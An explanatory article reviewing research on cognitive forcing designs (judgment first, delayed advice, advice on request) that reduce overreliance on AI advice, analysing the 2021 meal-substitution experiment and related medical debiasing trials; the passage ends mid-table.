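# Cognitive forcing in AI-assisted decisions: less overreliance, more effort, lower user preference

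## What cognitive forcing is and how overreliance is measured

Cognitive forcing is a family of interface designs for people who make decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The designs interrupt quick acceptance of the advice at the moment of decision and make the person reason about the case. Researchers in human-computer interaction took the idea from emergency medicine and use it to reduce overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong AI advice. The designs require more time and effort from users and may lead them to reject good advice as well as bad, so much of the research concerns whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

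In one example of overreliance, a woman sees a photograph of a plate of rice, grilled salmon and green beans. Her task is to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that has a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. An image-recognition program has missed the rice, so it suggests replacing the beans, which have the most carbohydrate of the ingredients it recognised. The screen shows the recognised ingredients and four possible substitutes, each with figures for flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. The woman knows that rice is starchy, but she glances at the figures, which look carefully calculated, and replaces the beans.

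The plate is invented, but the task and the type of error come from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing. The woman used a simple explanation interface, which showed the suggestion and its explanation from the start. The experiment compared interfaces of this kind with three forcing designs, each of which would have changed her decision in a different way.

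With judgment first, she has to choose an ingredient before the AI's answer appears. She would probably choose the rice. When the AI then proposes the beans, its answer conflicts with hers. Buçinca and colleagues expected such a conflict to make people curious and lead them to read the explanation for its cause. With delayed advice, she looks at the photograph for 30 seconds under a message that the AI is processing the image. She may form a guess while she waits and then check the suggestion against it. With advice on request, the suggestion and explanation stay hidden until she clicks a button. The researchers considered this a light form of forcing because they expected people to engage more with an explanation they had asked for.

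None of these designs stops the woman from choosing the wrong answer. She can abandon the rice as soon as she sees that the program disagrees, look at her phone for 30 seconds, or click the button at once. The interface can make her wait or enter an answer, but it can only encourage her to think, so "forcing" is a rather strong word. Cognitive forcing still differs from friction in general, meaning any deliberate obstacle in an interface, because it is intended to provoke thought.

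### Wrong advice followed and right advice lost

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision that the person ought to have kept as overreliance. Experiments on AI advice usually measure only the first, as the share of wrong suggestions that a person follows. Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which the person rejects or ignores correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the two failures to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation.

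Both terms describe behaviour rather than trust. People may distrust a program and still accept its answer to save time or effort. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people accept good and bad advice.

A person who sees a wrong suggestion can follow it, choose a different wrong answer, or choose the right one. Buçinca and colleagues recorded all three outcomes, because a design achieves little if people reject the AI's mistake but make another of their own. Agreement with a wrong suggestion can also be coincidence, since some people would have made the same error unaided, so the researchers compared the assisted groups with people who answered the same questions without AI. A typical session also includes few wrong suggestions. Each participant in the 2021 experiment saw three per design, so one person's overreliance score could only be 0, 33,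 67 or 100 per cent, and the scores are useful only when averaged over many people.

Overreliance and underreliance can move in opposite directions. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 two-option decisions, of which the AI gets 75 right.

| | Simple explanation interface | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person follows it | 70 | 65 |
| AI right, person rejects it | 5 | 10 |
| AI wrong, person follows it | 15 | 10 |
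| AI wrong, person rejects it | 10 | 15 |
| Overreliance (share of 25 wrong suggestions followed) | 60% | 40% |
| Underreliance (share of 75 right suggestions rejected) | 7% | 13% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The forcing design cut overreliance by a third, but people's accuracy did not change, because they avoided five of the AI's mistakes but also rejected five of its correct answers.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *o* the overreliance rate and *u* the underreliance rate. With two options, the share of correct decisions is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). A forcing design raises accuracy only if the fall in *o* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rise in *u*. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, that ratio is 3, so a one-point rise in underreliance cancels a three-point fall in overreliance. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Forcing is therefore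 harder to justify on grounds of average accuracy when the AI is more accurate, even if the reduction in overreliance is large.

Having only two options also favors a forcing design, because anyone who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. With ten ingredients to choose from, a person who rightly rejects the beans may wrongly replace the salmon instead. If only 60% of the people who reject a wrong suggestion then find the right answer, the simple interface in the table yields 76 correct decisions and the forcing design 74. Some errors also do more harm than others. A hospital might accept several rejected good suggestions in exchange for avoiding one disaster, but accuracy would not reflect that benefit. A study that reports only overreliance therefore can't show whether a forcing design leads to more correct decisions or less harm.

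### Fast thinking, slow thinking and unread explanations

Buçinca and colleagues use dual-process theory, from cognitive psychology, to explain why the woman replaced the beans even though she knew about rice. The theory distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. System 1 is fast and automatic, and uses mental shortcuts called heuristics. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes effort. People rely on System 1 for most decisions because it is usually good enough.

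*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is red, warm and painful. This fits cellulitis, a skin infection, and a busy doctor may settle on that diagnosis too early. A careful history would reveal recent surgery, a period of immobility and the use of oral contraceptives, which raise the possibility of a blood clot in a deep vein.

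System 1 thinking is often useful. Much of an experienced doctor's skill is fast recognition of patterns, learned from cases that once needed slow thought. Slow thinking can also lead to errors. Hartigan and colleagues note that physicians who deliberate sometimes override their own sound judgment and defer to a senior colleague or an external resource. An AI suggestion is an external resource, so thinking harder about it could also lead a person to accept it over her own sound judgment.

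For AI advice, the theory applies mainly to explanations. Designers of explainable AI hoped that people would read the reasons for each suggestion and notice when they were bad. In the plate example, the mistake is visible on the screen because the list of recognised ingredients does not contain rice. To notice it, the woman has to compare the list with the photograph, and do so again for every new plate, including the many for which the program is right. Buçinca and colleagues think that people seldom do this, and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly. An explanation then serves as one more sign of competence. The figures for flavour similarity, for example, make the program look thorough whether or not anyone checks them. The researchers cite earlier work in which the mere presence of explanations increased trust in the AI and overreliance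 on it.

If that is right, a better explanation will not help a person who does not read it, so the interface has to give people a reason to read. This was the argument for forcing, but it remains an inference. The outcome measures in the 2021 experiment were choices and questionnaire ratings, which do not directly show whether someone was thinking quickly or slowly. Other researchers instead treat overreliance as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort.

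People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a stable trait psychologists call need for cognition. It concerns motivation, so a clever person can score low. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements about hard thinking describe them. Buçinca and colleagues used a short version with the four items that had the highest factor loadings in earlier work, meaning they were most closely tied to the trait. Participants filled it in after the first half of the task. Four items take less than a minute, which matters in a 15-minute online study, but a short scale generally measures individuals less precisely than a long one.

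According to the research that Buçinca and colleagues review, people high in need for cognition seek out more information and process it more deeply, while people low in it rely more on surface cues, such as a source's authority or fame. Because cognitive forcing works through extra thought, it might help most the people who already like to think. An average improvement could then hide a widening gap between users.

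### From emergency medicine to the interface

The term "cognitive forcing" predates its use with AI. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that doctors can learn to prevent them. His method relied on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Doctors learn which situations tend to produce errors and apply a deliberate countermeasure when they recognise one. Croskerry described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls. An example of a specific strategy would be to look for a second fracture on an X-ray of the hand after finding the first.

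Doctors apply this kind of forcing to themselves. A decade later, in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) placed such strategies within the wider class of forcing functions, which differ greatly in strength. At the strongest extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and mild encouragement is weaker still. They also described a habit that closely resembles judgment first. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and a clinician can ask colleagues to withhold their diagnosis until she has formed her own impression. The paper cites no published test of the practice.

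Checklists brought the idea closer to individual cases. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed three types: a general checklist to improve how doctors think, a list of possible diagnoses so that none is overlooked, and a list of common pitfalls and forcing functions for particular diseases. The general checklist includes a diagnostic time-out, a pause to review the case before settling on an answer. Hospitals that adopted checklists had already seen fewer surgical deaths and catheter infections. But the catheter checklist consisted of procedures to carry out, so its results don't show that a list can improve reasoning.

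In this literature, "cognitive forcing" refers to two different interventions. One is classroom training in advance, which works only if the doctor later remembers the lesson and recognizes when to apply it. The other is a prompt that appears with the case at the moment of decision, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to use it. Designers of AI interfaces adopted the prompt. Buçinca and colleagues justified this choice by claiming that forcing at decision time improves diagnosis more than education does, but the medical trials only partly support that claim.

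The evidence against training is fairly direct. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported a controlled trial with 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada. In the first week of an emergency medicine rotation, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases and how to counter them. The biases were the tendencies to stop searching after a first diagnosis and to settle on a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. The other 46 had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all of them took a computer-based examination with six test cases.

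In the cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained ones searched for the second. In the cases where the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it. Sherbino and colleagues also included two cases with no second diagnosis, to see whether training made students search too much. In those cases, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones named a second diagnosis anyway. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Both groups were at least as ready to find a second diagnosis when none existed as when one did, which suggests missing knowledge more than haste.

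The trial's evidence is limited because the researchers assigned whole rotations to training or control without randomisation. Their sample also gave them a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 20 percentage points, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Hartigan and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases of paediatric bipolar disorder. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman (2016) nevertheless concluded that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them to reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent gains. Norman was also an author of the McMaster trial, so the two sources are not independent.

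Prompts also have a mixed record. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW, whose letters stand for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Medical students and doctors from Britain, Ireland and North America worked online through ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half received a brief introduction to the checklist and had to complete it on screen after each case before continuing. The control group solved the same cases without it.

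Participants with the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, against 3.1 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45, *P* = 0.49). O'Sullivan and Schofield recruited 300 people but could analyse only 76, fewer than half of the 168 they had planned for, and their table of participants adds up to only 74. They suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, but even the upper end of the interval, less than half a case in ten, falls short of the 10% improvement they had hoped to find. The difficulty of the cases is a better explanation. Pilot studies had led them to expect about half of the answers to be correct, more than either group achieved, and on one case all but one participant answered incorrectly, which leaves little room for any tool to make a difference.

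A simpler explanation is that the checklist, called SLOW, may not have slowed people down. Participants who had it took 1,472 seconds on average and the others took 1,359, a difference of under two minutes over ten cases that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether participants had just clicked through it. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students at an Edinburgh hospital talked through the same cases aloud, most of them with the checklist. They received it well, and the researchers judged that it made their plans safer, although it did not improve accuracy in the trial. In the 2021 meal experiment, by contrast, people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked least.

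Other prompts did somewhat better. Hartigan and colleagues report that telling residents (doctors in specialist training) to slow down made them take longer without making them more accurate. In another study, conscious deliberation improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made medical students' diagnoses worse. A review of checklist trials from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) includes one in which neither of two checklists significantly improved the reading of electrocardiograms, although earlier studies had found that a checklist specific to that task helped. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 26 studies and estimated that such tools can slightly improve diagnostic accuracy. That is probably the fairest single estimate of how much a prompt could help before anyone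 applied the idea to AI.

The contrast between residents and students is consistent with the idea that more thought helps people who already have the knowledge to do better. The same condition applies to AI advice. The woman with the plate of rice has that knowledge, but it is much less clear that a 30-second wait would help someone who cannot tell which ingredient is starchy.

The medical trials also differ from the AI experiments in what people are supposed to doubt. A doctor using a SLOW checklist is supposed to doubt her own first impression, while a person using an AI is supposed to doubt its advice. Asking for the person's judgment first, or delaying the advice, is meant to give her an impression of her own to compare with the AI's. The students and doctors in the two medical trials had no adviser, so the trials did not measure overreliance.

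## How the 2021 meal experiment changed reliance on wrong AI advice

In the 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave people an AI adviser that was wrong on a quarter of the questions and counted how often they followed it. The researchers predicted that people would do better with forcing designs than with simple explanation interfaces when the AI was wrong (H1a), and therefore also do better over all the questions (H1b). The results supported H1a but not H1b.

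### The task and the simulated AI

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked an ingredient to remove, then a replacement for it. Each choice came from a menu of about ten ingredients, and the first menu included the main ingredients on the plate and several others. Someone guessing at random would find the main source of carbohydrate one time in ten and get both choices right one time in a hundred. The researchers chose nutrition because laypeople can do the task, whereas judges and clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit.

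The first choice had a clear answer, because one ingredient in each meal had far more carbohydrate than the rest. For the second, only a formula determined the correct answer. The researchers used a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients to list the ten substitutes closest in flavour to each ingredient. If *A* and *B* are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, their similarity is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of molecules they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two ingredients with 40 molecules each, 20 of them in common, would score 20/60, or 0.33.

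The researchers then ranked the ten substitutes by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, which favours substitutes that do fairly well on both. For example, a substitute with a similarity of 0.3 and a reduction of 0.9 scores 0.45, while one with a similarity of 0.5 and a reduction of 0.6 scores 0.55, even though the first has the higher ordinary average. Only the top-ranked substitute counted as correct.

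Participants could not tell by looking at a plate of food which substitute the formula ranked first. When the AI was wrong, it listed substitutes for the wrong ingredient, so a participant who correctly removed the rice still had to guess among ten alternatives. Identifying the source of carbohydrate is therefore a better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistake than the full decision, which also depended a good deal on luck.

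Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI instead of training a model so that they could control how often and how it failed. The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others it missed that ingredient, as with the rice, and named one that by design contained little carbohydrate. An earlier study by Buçinca, Gajos and others, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), used a similar kind of error. Its simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could discover this by comparing the photograph with the explanation. In the 2021 experiment the clue was an ingredient missing from a list, which is probably easier to overlook than one listed wrongly.

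### The six designs

One design showed only the photograph and the two menus, with no AI. Two others were simple explanation interfaces. The first was the one in the rice and beans example, and the second also showed how confident the AI was, but only when the AI was uncertain.

The three forcing designs (judgment first, delayed advice and advice on request) used the same suggestions and explanations as the plainer interface and changed only when, or whether, people saw them. The 30-second waits in the delayed-advice design add up to six and a half minutes over a block of 13 questions. The whole study, with two blocks, took 15 minutes on average.

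Because the content was the same, any difference in results should come from the forcing. The researchers can't be as confident about why it helped. They wanted people to engage with the explanations, but every AI design in the 2021 experiment included an explanation, whereas *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* had also tested a suggestion without one. A person who caught the missing rice may have read the ingredient list more carefully, or she may have looked at the plate and decided for herself before the list appeared.

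### Participants and exclusions

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, with a different randomly chosen design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with a wrong suggestion. Participants earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three recruitment batches received another $3. A batch averaged almost 90 people, so the bonus gave each person little reason to be careful.

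Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate. All 49 had also scored zero on the task. The researchers excluded another 12 people who had seen only exploratory designs, three of which were in the random draw but not in the published results. That left 199 participants. Among those who completed a demographic survey, the average age was 37, about two-thirds were men and 86% had a college degree or were studying for one.

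Excluding people who were clearly not trying was reasonable, but the rule may have removed more of them from some designs than from others. The AI always suggested an ingredient on the plate, even when it was the wrong one, so a careless person using a simple explanation interface could copy the suggestion and stay in the sample. A careless person who had no AI, or who had not requested its advice, had nothing to copy and was more likely to choose an ingredient missing from the plate and be excluded. If this happened often, the simple interfaces kept more careless users, and the experiment overstates how much forcing helped. The researchers report only the total number of exclusions, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was.

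### What people did with wrong suggestions

The table gives the main results as proportions. The researchers pooled the two simple explanation interfaces and the three forcing designs, and used a statistical model that accounted for each person contributing two blocks. Because the means are adjusted and rounded, they do not always add up to exactly 1.

| | No AI | Simple explanation interfaces | Forcing designs |
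|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions with a wrong suggestion** | | | |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Got the full decision right | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Followed the AI's full suggestion | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Made another wrong full decision | – | 0.68 | 0.65 |
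| **All questions** | | | |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Got the full decision right | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

When the AI named the wrong ingredient to remove, people using the simple interfaces followed its advice 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing lowered this to 48% (*p* = 0.003). The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The share who chose another wrong ingredient barely changed, so on average, people who avoided the AI's mistake because of forcing did not make a different one, even with ten ingredients to choose from.

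People with no AI found the source on 49% of the same questions. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for users of the simple interfaces and by 22 points for users of the forcing designs. Forcing prevented a little under half of this loss, but its users still did worse than people with no AI.

Some of the agreement with the AI was probably coincidence, but that can't explain why only 8% of answers were correct with the simple interfaces. The photographs and menus were the same, and a wrong suggestion caused most of the people who would otherwise have found the rice to miss it.

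The results for the full decision are weaker. Correct decisions rose from 3% to 9% (*p* = 0.003), but the fall in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant. This measure counted people as following the AI only if they accepted both the ingredient and its top substitute. With the simple interfaces, 64% accepted the ingredient but only 30% accepted both, so about 34% must have removed the beans and then chosen a different replacement. With forcing, the same subtraction gives 22%.

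Most of the fall in overreliance at the first step thus came from people who took only part of the AI's advice. Those who took all of it changed less. Perhaps they accepted everything without reading, or perhaps they studied the figures, saw that the first substitute had the best combination and never checked whether the beans were the right ingredient to replace. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, although a designer would want to respond to them differently.

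Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much carbohydrate people removed and how well they preserved the flavour. These measures give some credit for a good but not optimal substitute. On questions with wrong advice, the average carbohydrate reduction was 3% with the simple interfaces, 11% with forcing and 24% with no AI. Flavour similarity followed almost the same pattern, so the benefit of forcing on these questions does not depend on the strict scoring of the full decision.

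### What people did with correct suggestions

Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. People found the carbohydrate source 56% of the time with the simple interfaces and 57% with forcing, and got the full decision right 35% and 33% of the time, respectively. Both kinds of interface were clearly better than no AI. The researchers had predicted a further gain from forcing (H1b) but found no support for it.

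Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but mean overall accuracy rose by only one point. The 19-point gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, which suggests that people did worse on the questions where the AI was right. The published tables do not give accuracy on those questions, but it can be estimated from the published means.

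Let *r* be accuracy when the AI is right and *w* accuracy when it is wrong. With nine correct suggestions and three wrong ones, overall accuracy is 0.75*r* + 0.25*w*. For finding the source of carbohydrate, this gives:

- Simple explanation interfaces: *r* = (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72
- Forcing designs: *r* = (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

Over 12 questions, a user of a forcing design would gain 0.57 of a correct answer on the three with wrong advice and lose about 0.45 on the other nine, a net gain of about a tenth of a question. For the full decision, the same method gives a fall in accuracy from 0.46 to 0.41 when the advice is correct. That is a loss of about 0.4 of a question over the nine, which is larger than the gain of 0.18 on the three with wrong advice.

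These figures are calculations from rounded means, and Buçinca and colleagues did not publish them. Rounding alone could put the five-point loss anywhere between about three and seven points. Chance is a bigger concern because the overall means have standard errors of about two points each, so the true loss could be zero. The same uncertainty applies to the failure of H1b. An overall improvement of five points would have been hard to detect in a sample of this size, and the experiment does not rule one out.

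When the AI is right 75% of the time, each point lost on correct advice cancels three points gained on wrong advice. Forcing did only slightly better than that, with an estimated gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on correct advice. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing would start to lower average accuracy once the AI was right about 79% of the time. Whether forcing is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

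### Did people become more discerning or just ignore the AI?

A design can reduce overreliance by making people ignore the AI altogether. This is a particular worry when people must click a button to see the AI's advice, since those who never click can't follow a wrong suggestion. The researchers' listed performance measures do not include how often people clicked.

The no-AI group allows a rough check of whether the forcing designs simply made people ignore the AI at random. By the calculation above, unaided people found the source on about 40% of the questions for which the AI would have been right. If users of the forcing designs had ignored the AI in a random share of cases and otherwise behaved like users of the simple interfaces, they would have had to ignore it 46% of the time to raise their accuracy on wrong advice from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy on correct advice would then have fallen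 from 72% to about 57%, but the estimate from the published means is 67%.

Forcing seems to have made people more selective, and they lost less good advice than they would have by simply ignoring the AI. This is more encouraging than the flat overall result, but the check assumes that people ignored the AI at random. If those who ignored it mostly knew the answer already, they would have lost little, and the figures would look much the same even if nobody had examined the suggestions more closely.

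### Why people still did worse than the AI

People with either kind of interface did much worse than the AI alone, which named the right ingredient 75% of the time. A person who accepted every suggestion would also have scored 75%, but users of the simple interfaces scored 56%. They did slightly better than the AI on the questions it got wrong, so the entire gap came from questions where the AI was right and people chose something else. Buçinca and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to overreliance, which they wrote that forcing had reduced but not eliminated, but that explanation doesn't fit these scores very well.

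*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in research on AI advice more generally. When people with an AI outperform people alone but not the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who use the usual definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong suggestion, tend to find that accepting bad advice is the main source of error.

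Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from what she would have chosen alone. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who knows, from the available information, whether she or the AI is more likely to be right in each case. A person can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely. She can also follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The minimum standard for successful collaboration is the accuracy of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. In the meal experiment, this was 75%.

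On this view, forcing probably made people better at choosing when to follow the AI, but also made them follow it less often, even though they were already underusing it. Based on the means, people agreed with the AI's choice of ingredient on about 70% of questions with the simple interfaces and 62% with forcing. These rates only approximate what Guo and colleagues propose, because agreement includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Of the designs with AI, only the judgment-first design recorded the person's own answer, so the others could not be fully analyzed this way.

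The overreliance was real. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people did far worse than they would have done alone, and forcing helped. But to perform as well as the AI, they also needed to accept more of its correct suggestions, and nothing in the forcing designs encouraged them to.

### Comparing the three forcing designs

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but this does not show that they work equally well. The tests on wrong advice covered only 663 decisions across the five designs with AI. At three decisions per block, that is 221 blocks, or about 44 per design. The two simple interfaces did not differ significantly from each other either, so there is no evidence that the confidence statement helped.

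With so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference between the three forcing designs. Judging by the standard error for all three together, two designs would have had to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and by more after a correction for multiple comparisons. Forcing improved this measure by 19 points on average, so one design might have done very little while the other two produced most of the improvement. The published means pool all three, so they can't be used to rank the designs, and a designer who adopts only the 30-second wait cannot assume that it will have the average effect.

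The results are also limited because Buçinca and colleagues tested only one task, in which mistakes had no consequences. They are somewhat confident that the findings will generalise, because earlier research shows that experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. That research is a good reason to expect experts to overrely on AI, but a weaker reason to expect cognitive forcing to help them, as the medical trials showed.

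The AI also made only one kind of mistake, which anyone who knew that rice is starchy could catch by looking at the photograph. Looking longer would not help people find an error with no visible sign. The AI was wrong on one in four questions, which gave people more reason to stay alert than an error rate of one in a hundred would.

In *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2022) suggests that results like these have a modest use as a baseline. Researchers can use the effect of interrupting people to estimate how much people improve merely by paying attention, then check whether a more elaborate remedy, such as a new type of explanation, does any better. She also warns that a "small nudge, big effect" finding can hide the different reasons people have for not thinking. The meal experiment makes a good baseline because its forcing designs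 added no new information.

Many studies evaluate AI explanations with proxy tasks, in which people see an explanation and try to predict what the AI will say. Buçinca and colleagues argue that these tasks resemble a strong form of cognitive forcing because they make people attend to the AI. The researchers therefore expect proxy tasks to make explanations look more useful than they are when people make their own decisions.

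### How later papers describe the experiment

Later work has emphasized the fall in overreliance more than the failure of H1b. The abstracts of the paper itself and of Buçinca's dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), mention only the fall in overreliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists the three designs correctly but includes forcing among interventions "proved to be highly effective" against unwanted patterns of reliance. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), rates cognitive forcing as having a positive influence on appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance normally means accepting correct advice as well as rejecting wrong advice, but the meal experiment found a benefit only for rejecting wrong advice.

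None of the three designs in the 2021 experiment required participants to consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) says the experiment did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) accurately describes cognitive forcing as withholding information or asking users to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's.

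Asking people about possible errors tells them what to look for, whereas a delay leaves them to decide whether to look. The meal experiment tested delaying the advice, hiding it and having people answer first, so it does not show whether asking people to find fault with a suggestion would work better or worse. Ghosh and colleagues also write that stricter forcing improved decisions but reduced usability. In the experiment, however, decisions improved only when the AI was wrong, and the stricter designs did not differ significantly from the lighter one.

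## Effort, preference and need for cognition in the 2021 meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like the forcing designs less because of the extra effort. They predicted a negative correlation between how acceptable people found an interface and how well they handled wrong advice when using it (H2). The results matched this prediction, but they are weaker evidence of a downside for users than the paper's abstract suggests.

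### How participants rated the designs

After each block of questions, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

| | No AI | Simple explanation interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: "I would like to use this system frequently." | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust: "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
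| Difficulty: "I found this task difficult." | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity: "The system was complex." | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the difference in complexity between the simple interfaces and the forcing designs was statistically significant. Preference and trust were each less than a fifth of a point lower with forcing. For trust, the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of 0.03, so forcing may have reduced trust moderately or not at all. The gap in preference was much larger for people with no AI, who rated theirs 0.65 points below users of the simple interfaces and about half a point below users of the forcing designs.

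The two average difficulty ratings are almost identical, which is surprising if forcing made people think harder. Participants may not have thought much harder, but the difficulty statement is also a poor measure of effort. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that a task, such as making out a degraded image, can be difficult without being effortful. Conversely, a participant might check every ingredient list carefully and still call the task easy. None of the other three statements was about effort, so the ratings do not show whether forcing required more of it.

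The complexity ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the version with no AI as significantly more complex than the simple interfaces, although its screen showed much less. They may have been rating how hard the task felt as much as how complicated the screen was.

Each participant saw two of the nine designs, three of which were exploratory, so only about 36 of the 199 would have used both a simple interface and a forcing design. The comparison is therefore mostly between different people, who may use a five-point scale differently. Participants also never had to choose between designs, which would have tested preference better than asking whether they would like to use a system "frequently".

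### What the correlations can show

In their abstract, Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is correlations between ratings and performance. Comparing individual designs could not establish the claim, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

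When the AI was wrong, people who reported less trust and a weaker preference made more correct choices, for both the carbohydrate source and the full decision. People who found the task more difficult also identified the source more often. When the AI was right, those who found the task difficult or the system complex did worse. These correlations were statistically significant, but the paper's text does not give their size.

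Such correlations could arise even if everyone used the same interface. Suppose that half the users are suspicious of AI, rate their trust at 3 and find the right ingredient on 30% of the questions where the AI's advice is wrong. The other half are trusting, rate their trust at 4.5 and find it on 5%. Trust and performance would then be negatively correlated.

Participants gave their ratings after finishing a block, so anyone who had noticed three bad suggestions had good reason to trust the AI less and to be less keen on using it again. Lower trust would then be a result of catching the errors, and a fairly accurate judgment of an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Consistent with this, people who trusted the AI more followed its wrong suggestions more often, but trust had no significant correlation with following its correct ones.

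The people with no AI also complicate the correlations for preference and difficulty. On the questions where the AI would have been wrong, they found the source far more often than anyone else, and they also liked their version least and found the task hardest. Including them could be enough to make the correlation negative for preference and positive for difficulty, and the paper's text does not state whether the calculation included them. The correlation for trust does not have this problem because people with no AI did not rate trust.

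The correlations therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, namely that people who did well when the AI's advice was wrong tended to like and trust the AI less. The direct comparison tests whether forcing itself made people like an interface less, and the average difference there was small and not statistically significant.

### Results by need for cognition

The average difference in preference is small, but there is a larger difference between two groups of users. Buçinca and colleagues used the four-item questionnaire on need for cognition to check who benefited from forcing, and they divided participants at the median score. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference between the simple interfaces and the forcing designs within a group.

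| | High group, simple | High group, forcing | Low group, simple | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions with a wrong suggestion** | | | | |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 0.77 | 0.57* | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 0.08 | 0.29* | 0.09 | 0.26* |
| Got the full decision right | 0.02 | 0.11* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
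| **All questions** | | | | |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Got the full decision right | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| **Ratings** | | | | |
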